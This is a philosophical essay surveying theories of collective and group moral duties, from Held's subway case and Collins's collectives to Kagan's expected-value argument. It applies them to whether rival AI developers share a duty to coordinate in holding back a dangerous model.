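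A company also has no feelings. Haksar (1998), in *Collectives and moral agency*, remarks that not even God could send the International Monetary Fund to hell, because the Fund, as a body, cannot deserve to suffer in the way a person can. This is a good reason to doubt that companies deserve punishment in the fullest sense, but a weaker reason to doubt that they have duties. Haksar observes that we tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and may punish the child if this does some good, without thinking that the child deserves to suffer. Collins also separates duties from blame, but does so because a duty guides a decision before anyone makes it, whereas blame comes afterwards. A company that can weigh moral reasons before it decides can use that guidance whether or not it can feel remorse.

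Companies in which one person makes all the decisions are harder to classify. Collins counts a group as an agent even if its leader decides everything. Gendreau (2020), in a review of *Group Duties*, explains that the leader must decide as leader, not in their own interests, and that the members must be committed to the procedure and free to leave. Gendreau worries about how much the members must know. If the leader secretly settles matters by rolling dice, staff who would resign if they found out hardly seem committed to the procedure. Similarly, if a founder who controls an AI company orders a release for personal glory while the staff believe the decision followed a careful review, it is doubtful that the company has decided anything.

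Even a well-run company may respond only to profit. List says that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested agent better than any human does. A firm that could not respond to any other kind of reason would be an agent without duties, and List proposes that regulators should let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to be held responsible. Most companies can respond to other reasons, and for them the pursuit of profit affects how much a duty weighs. Wringe, in *Collective Obligations*, suggests that a company's pro tanto duty to treat its employees fairly might give way to its duty to its shareholders, but its duty not to have rival chief executives murdered could not. A duty to coordinate that is grounded in outcomes would be hard for the duty to shareholders to outweigh if coordination prevented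 very great harm.

A company's duty does not excuse the people in it. List holds that they can share responsibility for what the company does by carrying out its decisions, authorising them or designing its procedures. Collins adds that they have duties to use their roles to get the company to do what it should.

States qualify as bearers of duties more easily than many companies do. Collins points out that the United Kingdom takes in votes, petitions and evidence, reaches decisions through Parliament, ministries and courts, and gives people roles in carrying those decisions out. The UK can therefore have a duty to shelter people fleeing conflict, although showing that it does have one takes a further moral argument. Many people never chose their state, and Collins allows that coerced members may have weaker duties, but this affects what citizens must do, not whether the state can have a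 duty. By the same reasoning, a state can have a duty to coordinate with other states over AI. It can also make rules that bind every developer within its borders, which no developer can do.

### Held's subway and Wringe's office

A group of states or companies is a different case, because it usually has no shared procedure for making decisions. The modern debate about such groups starts from Virginia Held's 1970 article on whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible. In its best-known case, unrelated passengers in a subway car witness an assault. Blomberg and Petersson (2020) write that the group seems to have an obligation to stop the assault even if no passenger could help by intervening alone. Held concluded that we can reasonably hold such a collection responsible for failing to act together. According to Petersson, defenders of this view think the group's failure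 may be that it did not organise itself or adopt a way of deciding.

The philosopher Stanley Bates objected that the people in Held's examples already discuss what to do and have at least an informal way of deciding. There must also be some limit on which collections of people count. Petersson points out that if a girder has trapped someone and any two people could lift it, every pair who didn't is equally involved in the victim's death. Most of us would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly chose not to. Schmid sets a similar limit in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, arguing that strangers who never teamed up can still be to blame together if they had the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together.

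Held and Schmid mainly discuss blame, but Bill Wringe defends forward-looking duties. His *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* answers the usual argument against them, which is that only an agent can have an obligation and an unstructured group is not an agent. The objection is appealing partly because an obligation must be able to influence somebody's thinking, and an unstructured group cannot think. Wringe replies that a group can have an obligation that is addressed to its members. If small children must keep quiet in a theatre, we address this demand to their parents, who must do something different from what the children must do. Similarly, Germans in 1945 may together have had an obligation to bring Nazi officials to justice. No individual German could put anyone on trial, but each could help to build a state with courts.

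This shows that an obligation can influence what people do even when the group that has it cannot think. But the theatre example is awkward for Wringe, because it is at least as natural to say that only the parents have an obligation, which is to keep their children quiet. Blomberg and Petersson also see a problem with separating the group that has an obligation from the people who can think about it.

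Wringe argues more directly for group obligations in *Collective Obligations*. In the paper's example, two people share an office whose roof is starting to collapse. A can describe the damage but cannot use email, and B can use email but knows nothing about roofs. They ought to get a warning to the right person, so A ought to dictate and B ought to type. If their abilities were swapped, their individual obligations would swap too, but together they would still be obliged to send the warning. Wringe infers that the shared obligation is more basic and gives rise to the individual ones.

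The swap does show that something stays the same while the individual obligations change, but it need not be an obligation. In both versions it matters that someone gets the warning, and the pair can send it. Collins thinks the value of an outcome and the group's ability to bring it about are enough to explain why each person must do their part. This should appeal to anyone who grounds duties in outcomes, because it derives what A and B must each do directly from the danger.

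### Collins's three kinds of group

Everything so far has treated unstructured groups alike, but Collins divides groups into three kinds. "Collective" is Collins's name for a group agent, and coalitions and combinations are both unstructured groups:

| Kind of group | What makes it one | Collins's examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Collective** | A working procedure for deciding together, which can take in moral reasons | A state; friends on a beach who talk until they agree; companies fixing prices |
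| **Coalition** | No such procedure, but a goal that everyone openly shares and a readiness to respond to one another in pursuing it | Environmentalists; the oil lobby; sunbathers who all want to keep a polite distance |
| **Combination** | Neither of these | The people in a pub; humanity; the international community |

The members of a coalition must all have exactly the same goal. If Stephanie and Holly play tennis and each wants to win, they have different goals, because one wants Stephanie to win and the other wants Holly to win, although they may share the goal of having a game. Bankers who each want only their own bank to survive do not form a coalition.

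Collins argues that only collectives can have duties. Björnsson sets out the main argument in roughly these steps:

1. To fulfil a duty, and not just happen to do what it requires, is to deserve moral praise.
2. Someone deserves moral praise for an act only if their reasons for doing it match what makes it right.
3. Anyone who acts for such reasons has made a decision.
4. Anything that can have duties must be able to fulfil at least one duty.
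5. So anything that can have duties must be able to make decisions.

Collins adds that a group can make decisions only if its members already share a procedure for making them. Strangers on a beach don't, so they have no duty as a group to rescue the swimmer. The argument's main support is that it explains why dogs, babies and tables have no duties while most adults do. When people say that the strangers ought to save the swimmer, Collins takes them to mean that each stranger has a coordination duty. On this view, rival developers with no shared procedure have no duty as a group to coordinate, although each developer may have a coordination duty.

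### Sharing a duty without a procedure

Björnsson argues against the third step with the case of Fara, who is destitute and sees that a stranger has left a wallet on the next seat. It never occurs to Fara to keep it. Fara deserves praise for leaving the wallet alone, but did not decide to do so in any ordinary sense. If "decision" also covers unconscious processes, the step becomes easier to accept. But then the strangers who formed a human chain into the sea seem to have made a decision too, through a series of small choices that each responded to the need for a rescue.

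In *Group Duties: Response to Critics*, Collins answers that Fara must at some time have made a relevant decision, perhaps about what kind of person to be. If not, we may admire Fara but should not give moral praise. The human chain makes no decision, because a decision creates intentions and governs what its maker does next, and the chain has no mind in which this could happen. A change in the wind could also bring a swimmer to safety, but it would not be a decision.

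That is a fair reply about the chain, but Björnsson has a better objection. Strangers on a beach can easily become able to make a group decision, since one need only suggest a plan and the others agree to it. They might agree on a rescue within seconds, while some parliamentary procedures take years. People also often notice a duty before deciding what to do about it, so it is unclear why the strangers would need a procedure beforehand. Collins replies that the ability to decide has to be a standing one, and that a group which has yet to set up a procedure only has the ability to become something that can decide. But Wringe points out that a borrower with no money on them must still repay a loan if they can go to the bank. It is hard to see why a group that could organise itself in ten seconds should be as unable to owe a duty as a table is.

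On Björnsson's own account, a group has an obligation to do something if doing it is morally important and the group would be sure to do it, in a normal way, if every member cared as much as morality can demand. This does not require a group decision, and it also covers duties that nobody needs to think about. For example, a small ferry would capsize if many of its passengers moved sideways at once. Björnsson thinks the passengers have a duty not to capsize it, although they are sitting quietly and none of them needs to do anything about the others. Collins replies that each passenger meets an individual duty just by sitting still, and concedes that such duties need not involve any thought about the outcome.

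Björnsson is open to a compromise in which only unified agents have basic duties, while unstructured groups have duties that derive from what morality demands of their members. Collins rejects even this. But their views are closer than this suggests, because both start from what individuals must do or care about. Björnsson adds that something morally significant has gone wrong when a group fails to produce a result it would have produced if its members had all cared enough.

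Olle Blomberg builds on we-reasoning. If someone tells the strangers "you ought to rescue the swimmer", meaning all of them, each can start from this in working out what they should do together. Collins objects that I could also think about what my dog ought to do, from the dog's point of view, without giving the dog a duty. The comparison seems unfair to Blomberg, because every stranger on the beach can understand my conclusion and the dog cannot. But it does show that thinking on a group's behalf is not enough to give the group a duty.

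Blomberg also argues that a shared duty is needed to explain why each person should choose the better option in a hi-lo case. Collins thinks that the members of a coalition do not need one. They openly share a goal and all believe that one combination of acts serves it best, so each may presume that the others will do their part. Blomberg doubts that the shared goal gives anyone evidence that the others will do so, since Agnetha and Benny shared a goal and still had no way to predict each other. Collins replies that the presumption is no more mysterious than the change of standpoint that we-reasoning requires. That may be true, but then Blomberg and Collins both rely on something that neither has fully explained.

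### A handful of firms

None of these philosophers discusses AI developers in this exchange, so applying their views to developers takes some extrapolation. Suppose five developers could together hold back a dangerous kind of model, and their chief executives know one another and talk occasionally. The developers are better placed than strangers on a beach to make an agreement, but they also have more to gain by acting independently.

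Collins points out that rival developers who talk to each other become a group agent only if they are also committed to abiding by the results. They would meet this condition if they treated a body's votes as settling the matter, even if they went on competing for customers, but not if any of them could ignore the body's recommendations. Collins allows that companies fixing prices can form a collective, so being rivals does not prevent developers from forming one.

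A developer that refused to help set up such a body, to avoid a shared duty, could still be breaching a duty of its own, even though no group yet existed to have one. A similar problem arises when people leave a group to escape the duties of membership. Wringe remarks that a duty which ends when one refuses to perform it "isn't much of a duty". Collins answers that someone who leaves may still have an ordinary individual duty to rejoin, or to influence the group from outside.

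Without a common procedure, the five developers are either a coalition or a combination. If each wants to build the leading model itself, they have five different goals, like the tennis players. They may also share a goal, such as avoiding a catastrophe. Collins says everyone in a café shares the goal that no bomb goes off there, even if nobody is thinking about it. But the members of a coalition must also be disposed to respond to one another in pursuing their goal, and a developer that wants to avoid a catastrophe may have no such disposition towards its rivals. If the five are only a combination, each must judge from the evidence what the others will do, and cannot presume they will play their part.

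Members of a group may misjudge what the others will do. Collins discusses people on a trail ride whose companion Jane falls from a horse. If each rider wants to help Jane but wrongly assumes that the others want to ride on, each will plan on getting no help. Five developers could make the same mistake if each privately preferred to slow down but was certain that the other four were determined to race. Honest conversation might then be enough to make them a coalition.

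On Björnsson's account, the strangers on the beach can easily share an obligation because they can all see the swimmer. It is harder for the developers to share one. Suppose that all five cared as much as they should about the public but disagreed about how dangerous the model was. Their caring would not ensure that they held it back, so they would have no shared obligation to do so. They might still share an obligation to set up a way of settling the disagreement, if caring enough would lead them to do that. Similarly, on Held's view, a group can be at fault for never having organised itself.

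Blomberg's account raises the separate problem of whether a company can do we-reasoning. Its executives can, and it can put the question "what should the five of us do?" on its board's agenda. But if its rules allowed the board to consider only the company's own returns, the company could not take up the group's standpoint, even if its executives were willing.

### When no firm has breached a duty of its own

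It often makes no practical difference whether the five share a duty or only have one each, but it matters when they fail together and none has breached a duty of its own. In a case from Björnsson, you, Kim and Jo could save a drowning swimmer, but only if all three joined in. Kim and Jo would refuse whatever you did, but none of you has any evidence of this, or even that the rescue is possible. Björnsson thinks that the three of you still have a duty to save the swimmer, but that you yourself have no duty to signal your willingness, because it would achieve nothing. Collins replies that you should signal if it involves no sacrifice at all, since the others would then know that the failure was theirs alone. If it involves any sacrifice, Collins accepts that you may have no duty to signal.

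Suppose that holding back would do good only if all five developers did it. Each is set on going ahead, and an approach from any one of them would have had some drawback and would not have changed the others' minds. On Collins's view there may be no duty here, so a disaster could follow without anyone having breached one. On Blomberg's view, the five have together failed to do what they ought to have done. Björnsson's view has the same result if enough caring would have led them all to hold back.

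On Björnsson's account, though, if the five had an obligation to hold back, they would have done so had they all cared enough. They did not hold back, so at least one of them cared too little and can be criticized for that, even if it breached no duty to act. A company can care in this sense because Björnsson takes caring about something to mean being disposed to notice what affects it and to spend resources on making it go better, neither of which requires feelings.

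*Distributing Collective Obligation* (Aas 2015) makes it even harder for a developer to excuse itself. Aas argues that a member of a group with an obligation may leave its own part undone only if it reasonably doubts that the others will do theirs and stands ready to act in case they do. A developer that would have gone ahead even if the others had held back fails the second condition. On this view, the developers could fail together without any one of them breaching its duty only if each was ready to hold back and had good reason to doubt that the others would, as in the mistake about the trail ride.

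A shared duty grounded in outcomes adds little to a developer's own duty when it is deciding what to do next, because the harm that the five could prevent is the same either way and the developer should not count it twice. Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, proposes that we stop attributing obligations to uncoordinated groups and instead build better people, who will coordinate spontaneously when they need to, or better groups, with a framework already in place. Spontaneous coordination may be enough on a beach, but rival companies have more use for the framework. If they set one up and all committed to following it, Collins would agree with Björnsson and Blomberg that the companies as a group could have a duty.

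## What must each party do before the others have agreed?

Rival companies that set up a common framework could owe a duty together, but somebody has to make the first move towards one before anyone can count on the others. Suppose Ruth is one of six strangers on a beach. A current has carried a swimmer out, and none of the six has yet moved or spoken. Four of them could reach the swimmer safely by forming a human chain, but anyone who wades out alone may drown too.

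Ruth can't have an unconditional duty to do her part. In *Distributing Collective Obligation*, Aas describes a towing company in which the owner provides a truck and a lot, the dispatcher takes the calls and the driver hitches up the cars. If the owner hasn't provided a lot, the driver has nowhere to take a car and shouldn't hitch one up. A duty to do her part if the others do theirs isn't enough either. Schwenkenbecher (2019) points out in *Collective Moral Obligations* that if everybody has only this conditional duty, each may wait for the rest. If nobody acts, the condition isn't met for anybody, so nobody has a duty to act.

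Even willing people can get stuck like this. Aas credits the philosopher Robert Goodin with showing that "I will if you will" is too weak, because two people can both mean it sincerely and still not act. They need something closer to "I will if you will, and I will if you would follow me". Two people who are willing in this stronger way can start, because each was waiting only for the other to be willing.

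### Four accounts of what Ruth owes

On the view Collins defends in *Collectives' duties and collectivization duties* (2013), Ruth must take steps towards turning the six strangers into a group that can decide and act. Until then, Collins thinks, no group has a duty to save the swimmer. Ruth can propose a chain, ask who is the strongest swimmer, or agree to follow whoever takes charge. According to *The Epistemology of Group Duties* (Schwenkenbecher 2020), Collins later limited the duty to take such steps to cases where the new group would secure the good result and no other group would do so better. So Ruth needn't organise anybody if lifeguards are already running down the beach.

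Forming a group may take only a sentence, which makes it hard to see why that sentence matters so much. Schwenkenbecher describes the real accident behind the case of Jane, who fell from a horse on a trail ride. Schwenkenbecher told the other rider, Alice, to take the horses, and went to Jane. On Collins's later view, those words made the two riders a group with a duty, but they would have had only individual duties if they had exchanged a glance and then done the same things. A passing cyclist also helped carry the stretcher, and no one had settled whether the cyclist belonged to the group.

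Collins's later principle of responsiveness works better in such cases. Each person must respond to both the emergency and what the others do. According to the review of *Group Duties*, this holds whether or not they end up forming a group. If two people are already wading out, Ruth should take the nearer one's hand instead of stopping to organize a group.

Schwenkenbecher thinks Ruth should start from the rescue and work back to her own part in it, which is we-reasoning. The fullest statement is by Schwenkenbecher, in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021). Schwenkenbecher (2023), in *Commentary for NASSP Award Symposium*, repeats the book's three conditions, on which several people have a pro tanto duty together if:

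- there is a morally significant problem that they can deal with together but not individually;
- conscientious deliberation leads all of them, or enough of them, to believe that something they can do together is the morally best response;
- all of them, or enough of them, are in a position to work out what each should do to bring it about.

Ruth does not need to know that the others will help. Schwenkenbecher imagines two people in separate rooms, each with a red button. If both press, a person trapped under a log goes free, but neither can find out what the other is doing. Most people would say that both must press. Schwenkenbecher explains this with the philosopher Christopher Woodard's idea that an act can be worth doing because it is part of a good pattern of acts, rather than because it makes the pattern more likely. The example doesn't establish that explanation, since pressing the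 button has no downside and might save a life, which is reason enough for anyone who cares about results.

Schwenkenbecher's point about evidence helps Ruth more. On this view, what people must do depends on what they would believe if they looked into the matter conscientiously. They therefore have to look for evidence and, because others need it too, supply it. Ruth shouldn't treat the others' hesitation as a fixed fact, like the strength of the current, when shouting "come and help me" might change it. But Schwenkenbecher accepts that if well-informed people of goodwill reasonably disagree about what would be best, they have no joint duty to do it.

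Aas reaches a different answer by criticizing Holly Lawford-Smith's proposal that each member must do their part unless they reasonably believe that too few others will do theirs. Aas thinks this demands too much of people's beliefs and too little of their motives. Suppose that the Roman emperor Caligula's bodyguards could remove him only by killing him together. They can't safely discuss it, and any guard who starts an attempt that the rest don't join will suffer horribly. Each thinks that the others are probably decent men, so none can reasonably believe that the others would hang back. Lawford-Smith's proposal therefore requires each guard to strike, which seems far too much to ask. Now suppose that one guard would hang back even if he were sure the others would act. He is at fault and the others are not, although they all have the same evidence and act the same way.

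That guard lacks the readiness Aas requires of every member, which is to act once sure enough that the others will too. How sure a member needs to be depends on what happens if the others don't join in. A guard needs to be almost certain, while a person who loses nothing by pressing a button needs hardly any confidence. Ruth can walk to the water's edge with only a faint hope that others will join her, but she may wait until somebody is holding her hand before she goes in up to her neck.

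A party that is ready to act may have to take preparatory steps rather than wait. A customer who is willing to pay at a restaurant that takes only cash must be willing to go and get cash. Aas applies this to the German officers who might have killed Hitler if they had been able to trust one another. If a code of honour against lying kept them from evading the secret police, and they could give it up, then being ready to act meant being ready to give it up, signal to one another, and only then strike. They would have had no such duty if the danger was too great for the chance of success. Aas can therefore derive Collins's organising steps from readiness wherever organising is the only way for people to act together.

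Aas would use three questions to test any claim that the strangers together have a duty. Can enough of them form the intention to help if others will? Do they have sufficient reason to form it, given everything else at stake? If they formed it, would a rescue be likely enough to follow? The answer to one of these questions might be no if few of the six could swim, if there were sharks in the water, or if the strangers had no common language to plan in.

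On Björnsson's account, Ruth's duty begins earlier than on the others. She must care enough about what is morally at stake to notice what would help, and to be moved by it, when she has the chance. If she heard shouting and turned up her music, she has already failed, even though she never learned that there was a swimmer. If she does notice, she should do whatever a person who cared enough would do, which might be to shout, wade in or hold somebody's bag.

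The accounts come apart most clearly if we change one detail and suppose that the wind is too loud for anyone to hear anyone else:

| | Ruth can talk to the others | Nobody can hear anybody |
|---|---|---|
| **Collins (2013)** | Propose a chain, or agree to follow someone who does | Try to organise by gesture; if that is impossible, no duty to organise |
| **Schwenkenbecher** | See that a chain is best, then call people to it | Start on her own part in the chain, unless the evidence suggests the others won't join or the risk is too great |
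| **Aas** | Be ready to join, and let the others know it | Be ready, and go in as far as her confidence in the others justifies |
| **Björnsson** | Do what someone who cared enough about the swimmer would do | The same |

When the parties can talk, all four accounts support much the same behaviour, because talking is the easiest way to organise, to gather and give evidence, to show readiness and to act on concern. Their disagreements matter most when communication is impossible or dangerous. Rival companies are seldom in that position, since any of them can publish a statement.

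### Andrić's circularity argument

Each of these accounts can also serve to explain why the strangers have a duty as a group. They have one because they would save the swimmer, or probably would, if each did what he or she individually must. Andrić (2024), in *How Might Collective Duties be Grounded in Individual Duties?*, a chapter of Campbell and Torpman's volume, finds a difficulty in this explanation. We can't say what Ruth must do without mentioning the rescue, since she has to take steps towards it, reason about it, be ready to join it or care about what it would achieve. Suppose we describe the rescue as the thing that the group has a duty to carry out. The explanation then runs in a circle:

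1. The group has a duty to carry out the rescue because of what each member has a duty to do.
2. What each member has a duty to do is to help with whatever the group has a duty to carry out.
3. So the group's duty helps to explain itself.

The joint act needs some other description. Andrić considers three, each suggested by one of the accounts, and rejects them all.

Calling the rescue "morally important", as Björnsson's account suggests, is too weak, because a group may have a still more important reason not to do something important. We could call it "most morally important" instead, but Andrić can't see how that differs from saying that the group must do it, or would have to.

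Collins's account suggests that the rescue is "conditionally obligatory", meaning that the group would have a duty to carry it out if the group became an agent. Andrić asks why anybody should turn a conditional duty into an actual one. If I made you a promise, I would have a duty to keep it, but that gives me no reason to make the promise. This seems right, and it suggests that Ruth should organise the strangers because the swimmer will otherwise drown, not in order to create a new duty.

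Schwenkenbecher's account suggests describing the rescue as "optimal", and someone who grounds duties in outcomes will choose this description. It identifies the rescue by how good it would be, without mentioning a duty, so it isn't circular. Andrić grants that it is natural to think people have reason to promote good states of affairs. Andrić's objections to the description, mentioned earlier, concern acts beyond duty, rule consequentialism and Kantian views, and some are harder to answer than others.

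It might be best of all if the six also went after a second swimmer far beyond the rocks, but that would gravely risk their own lives and goes beyond their duty. A defender of "optimal" can say that Ruth must help bring about the best result the strangers can reach without any of them giving up more than morality can demand of one person. That limit concerns what individuals can owe, so it doesn't bring back the group's duty and the circle with it. But it does mean that impartial value doesn't fully explain the duty, because the danger to the swimmer gives rise to the duty and something else settles where it stops. A pro tanto duty is compatible with such a limit.

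Rule consequentialists will usually agree about what to do. A rule of joining in easy joint rescues would save many lives if people generally adopted it, so Ruth must help by their standard too. They will disagree when the best act on one occasion breaks a rule that does more good overall, for instance if the strangers could save the swimmer only by telling a kind of lie that would ruin trust if everyone told it.

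The disagreement with Kantians goes deeper. They can agree that Ruth must help, but not that she must help because the result would be best. Some philosophers respond by broadening "optimal", so that whatever a moral theory favours counts as "deontically optimal". Schwenkenbecher similarly allows the best option to be the one that complies with Kant's categorical imperative. Andrić replies that a Kantian gains nothing from the extra step. The strangers would have to act because acting was deontically optimal, and it would be deontically optimal because nothing else complied with the categorical imperative. The broadened term also comes close to meaning "what the group must do", the description we were trying to avoid.

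Andrić holds throughout that an account of shared duties should fit as many plausible moral theories as possible. "Optimal" fails that standard, but someone who grounds duties in outcomes has already committed to one kind of moral theory, so they don't need to meet the standard. They can also avoid the circularity by deriving Ruth's duty directly from the danger to the swimmer and leaving open whether the group also has a duty.

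Andrić also questions whether anyone can have a moral duty to reason in a certain way, to be ready or to care. On a traditional view, moral duties cover only what we can decide to do, and these may be no more open to decision than believing that the earth is flat. Andrić suggests treating them as duties of rationality, which fall on anyone who has to be moral in order to be rational. The doubt has less force against a company than against Ruth, because a company's dispositions of this kind are largely a matter of policy. A board can't make itself feel concern by voting, but it can vote to pay people to look for dangers, to require that their findings reach the people who approve releases, and to authorise a delay if rivals agree to one.

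### What a rival developer could owe now

None of these philosophers draws up a list for AI developers, so what follows applies their arguments to a case they don't discuss. Suppose, as before, that five developers could together hold back a dangerous kind of model, and that none of them knows what the other four would do. Each could already have a duty to:

- say openly on what terms it would hold back;
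- commit itself to holding back if enough of the others make the same commitment;
- accept inspection, so that the others can check that it is keeping its word;
- support an enforcer that can penalise any developer that breaks the agreement.

A developer that states its terms is doing what Ruth does when she calls to the others. It gives rivals the evidence that Schwenkenbecher says people owe one another, but only if the terms are definite. A rival's board can't plan around a statement that a developer "would welcome coordination" unless it also names the kind of model, the length of the delay, the test results that would end it and the companies that would have to take part. The developer should also publish its evidence of danger, because on Schwenkenbecher's view rivals who reasonably disagree about the danger have no duty to hold back with it. A developer can also use terms to avoid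 the duty. If it sets terms it knows its rivals can't meet, it is not ready in Aas's sense, however cooperative it sounds.

If two developers each promise to pause once the other has paused, both can keep their promises forever without pausing, a problem with conditional commitments that Goodin noticed. Each developer's promise should therefore depend on the other's commitment, not on the other's pause. For example, a developer might commit to stop on 1 March if four named rivals have signed the same commitment by then. It gives up very little until they sign, so it can hardly refuse to make the offer because of what it would lose by acting alone.

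Inspection matters because a developer may be entirely willing to stop but hold back for fear of being the only one, which is a milder version of the guards' position. If it opens its records and computing facilities to an outside inspector, the other four can trust it more easily, and it can fairly ask them to do the same.

Assurance will not be enough if a developer would gain by cheating even when the others comply, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Developers then need something that makes cheating unprofitable, such as a regulator, a treaty between states or an industry body with the power to fine its members. This step is closest to Collins's original proposal, since it involves building a body that can decide and act. Collins's later limit applies here too, so if an existing regulator could do the job better, developers should support it rather than found a weaker body of their own.

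On an outcome-grounded view, the more a step raises the chance of success, the larger the sacrifice it can justify. In Whiff and Poof's case, pushing together is worth 4 units more than both refraining. Suppose that a failed attempt loses them only what they sacrificed to make it. An announcement that loses them a tenth of a unit is then worth making if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. An inspection that loses them a full unit, perhaps because it exposes trade secrets, must raise the chance by more than 25 points. Nobody can measure a developer's options this precisely, but the comparison explains why a developer could owe its rivals a clear statement of terms well before it owed them access to its records.

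### Who bears how much

Even if all five developers agree that they should hold back together, they still don't know how much each must give up. Schulz (2023), in *So What's My Part?*, argues that this gap is quite general. A student climate society may have a duty to organise a protest, which requires getting permits, running publicity and painting a banner. With three members and one task each, there are six ways to share out the work, and the society's duty doesn't determine which one to use. Working out what each member must do requires another moral premise about how to divide the burden, which Schulz calls a distributive scheme.

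People often overlook this premise because someone has already supplied it. A lifeboat crew already knows who steers and who pulls the person aboard, while bystanders who take the same boat have to decide this on the spot. Rival developers are like the bystanders, but the roles they have to divide may cost billions.

Schulz thinks that recent theories of shared duties have neglected the question of who should do what. In Collins's account of structured groups, members must press for a set of roles that would be enough to achieve the result, and then play the roles they receive. But many sets of roles would be enough, and Collins doesn't say which to choose. The principle of responsiveness doesn't settle the question either, because each person must still work out what to contribute when responding to the others with a view to the result. Schwenkenbecher treats the division of contributions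 as secondary, arguing that an unfair division need not cancel the duty. Someone may reasonably give less towards a colleague's leaving present if others aren't paying their fair share, but refusing an unfair share is harder to justify when a life depends on it. Schulz accepts the point about urgency but replies that it still doesn't settle what each person has to do.

Schulz suggests borrowing from theories of distributive justice, which have long compared ways of dividing a cake. The guests might get equal slices, the hungriest might get the most, everyone might get at least some, or they might draw lots. Developers could divide their burden in similar ways, but "equal" is ambiguous. If all five delay for six months, they give up the same amount of time, but the delay could bankrupt a small company that depends on investors' money and barely affect one with a profitable search engine. If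 they all cut their training compute by a fifth, the largest gives up the most compute and may still keep its lead. They could also divide the burden by how much each can bear, or by how much each has added to the danger.

On an outcome-grounded view, the aim is to prevent the harm, so the developers should prefer a division that all of them are likely to accept and keep to. People are more likely to keep to arrangements they think are fair, and unfairness may also make the outcome worse in itself. But several divisions may be about equally good on these grounds, and the developers then need a convention, a vote or an arbitrator to choose among them.

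The developers don't have to settle any of this before they begin. All five can state their terms, and one developer's statement doesn't replace another's. They do have to divide burdensome work, such as the expense of an inspectorate or the length of each company's delay, because whatever one developer takes on, the others no longer have to do. Schulz observes that a blackmailer who takes on a partner halves the work but not the blame, and likewise five developers that fail together can't each claim only a fifth of the fault. A developer that thinks an equal delay would be unfair therefore has a poor excuse for staying silent, since it could propose a different division in the terms it publishes.

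## Does the duty lapse if others will not cooperate, or if one party changes nothing?

A developer that has neither published its terms nor let inspectors in might argue that its own restraint would change nothing, or that its rivals would never join in. Either excuse can be true without the other, though people often confuse them. The passers-by who lifted the burning car all cooperated, yet any one of them might have left without changing the result. If it takes two people to shift a beam and one has walked away, the other has nobody to lift with, even though their help would have been essential.

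### Beans and drops of water

The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave a famous case of the first kind in a 1975 article. A hundred bandits come upon a hundred villagers at lunch, each with a plate of a hundred baked beans, and each bandit eats one villager's plateful. The bandits have some qualms about doing this again, so the next week each takes a single bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but because losing one bean makes nobody's lunch noticeably worse, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", as Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover.

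Glover thought that each bandit did as much harm the second time as the first. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the article, this follows from Glover's Principle of Divisibility. When many acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act counts as a fraction of that harm, not as zero. The bandits eat 10,000 beans between them in either week, so each does harm equal to 100 beans, or one lunch. Glover applied the principle only where small effects accumulate. Elections are different because they have a sharp threshold. The vote that breaks a tie changes who wins, and further votes for the winner change nothing.

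Parfit's version concerns a benefit. Ten thousand men in the desert are painfully thirsty, and ten thousand people nearby can each pour a pint of water into a cart, whose driver will share it equally among the men. If everyone gives, each man gets a pint. But one person's pint adds only a ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, to each man's share, and none of the men can feel the difference. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, asks what the point of giving up the water is if the men will suffer just as much either way.

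Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objects to the idea that each drop relieves a little suffering, though too little for anyone to notice, because it is hard to make sense of a pain that gets worse without feeling any worse. Nor can each donor claim an equal share of whatever the group achieves. Kagan borrows a case from Parfit in which five people save 25 lives although four would have been enough. If each could claim five of those lives, the fifth person would be right to stay with the group rather than leave to save somebody else, even though the other four could save all 25 without help.

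### Kagan's appeal to expected value

Kagan thinks cases like these contain hidden triggers. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. A customer who doesn't know how many have sold that day has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting an order for 25 chickens, so on average each purchase causes one more chicken to be factory-farmed. The average is the same for any crate size T, because the customer has a 1 in T chance of affecting an order for T chickens. If the chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it, the purchase does more harm than good in expectation, even though it will most likely do no harm.

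One customer's purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. If exactly 25 people buy chickens, any one of them, not just the 25th, could have prevented the order by staying away. If 67 people buy, the butcher orders two crates, and would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed away.

The argument generalises. Suppose n people act, one of them triggers a harm of size B, and their acts also do a total good of g. Each act then does g/n of good and has a 1 in n chance of triggering the harm, so its expected value is g/n − B/n. If the group's acts together do more harm than good, each member's act also does more harm than good in expectation.

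Kagan extends this to harms that seem to have no trigger. In a case adapted from Parfit, a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches, and a different person controls each. All thousand together cause agony, but supposedly no single switch makes a difference the victim can feel. Kagan argues that this is impossible. With every switch off, the victim will say they are not in pain. If no single switch can change how they feel, they must give the same answer after each switch is flipped, including the thousandth, when they are in agony. So at least one switch must make a difference they can feel, and anyone who flips a switch risks flipping that one.

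Nefsky isn't convinced that every case of this kind must contain a sharp threshold. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) explains that even if there is one, the expected benefit may be too small to matter. Budolfson argues that, depending on how supply chains work, a customer's chance of changing production may be so small that the pleasure of the meal outweighs it. Likewise, a good chance of very slightly relieving one man's thirst might not outweigh the donor's interest in keeping the water.

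Kagan accepts another limit. If you knew for certain that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens today, you would know that your purchase changed nothing, and a consequentialist could object to it only if it had other effects, such as encouraging other people to buy. Anyone who grounds duties in outcomes should accept this, though some people find it disappointing.

### Helping, and making a result more secure

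Nefsky offers an answer that doesn't depend on the chance of being decisive. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), Nefsky separates contributions that make progress towards a result from contributions that are merely superfluous, and argues that an act can make progress without making the difference. As Asker sets out the account, an act can help to bring about a result if two things are still possible when the person acts:

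- The result fails to happen, at least partly because too few people act in this way.
- The result happens, at least partly because enough people do.

Asker illustrates this with people bailing out a leaking ship with buckets. If the ship has pumps that never fail and will start just in time, the bailing may be part of what keeps the ship afloat, but it doesn't help, because the ship was never going to sink. Without the pumps, every bucketful helps, even if no single bucketful decides whether the ship sinks.

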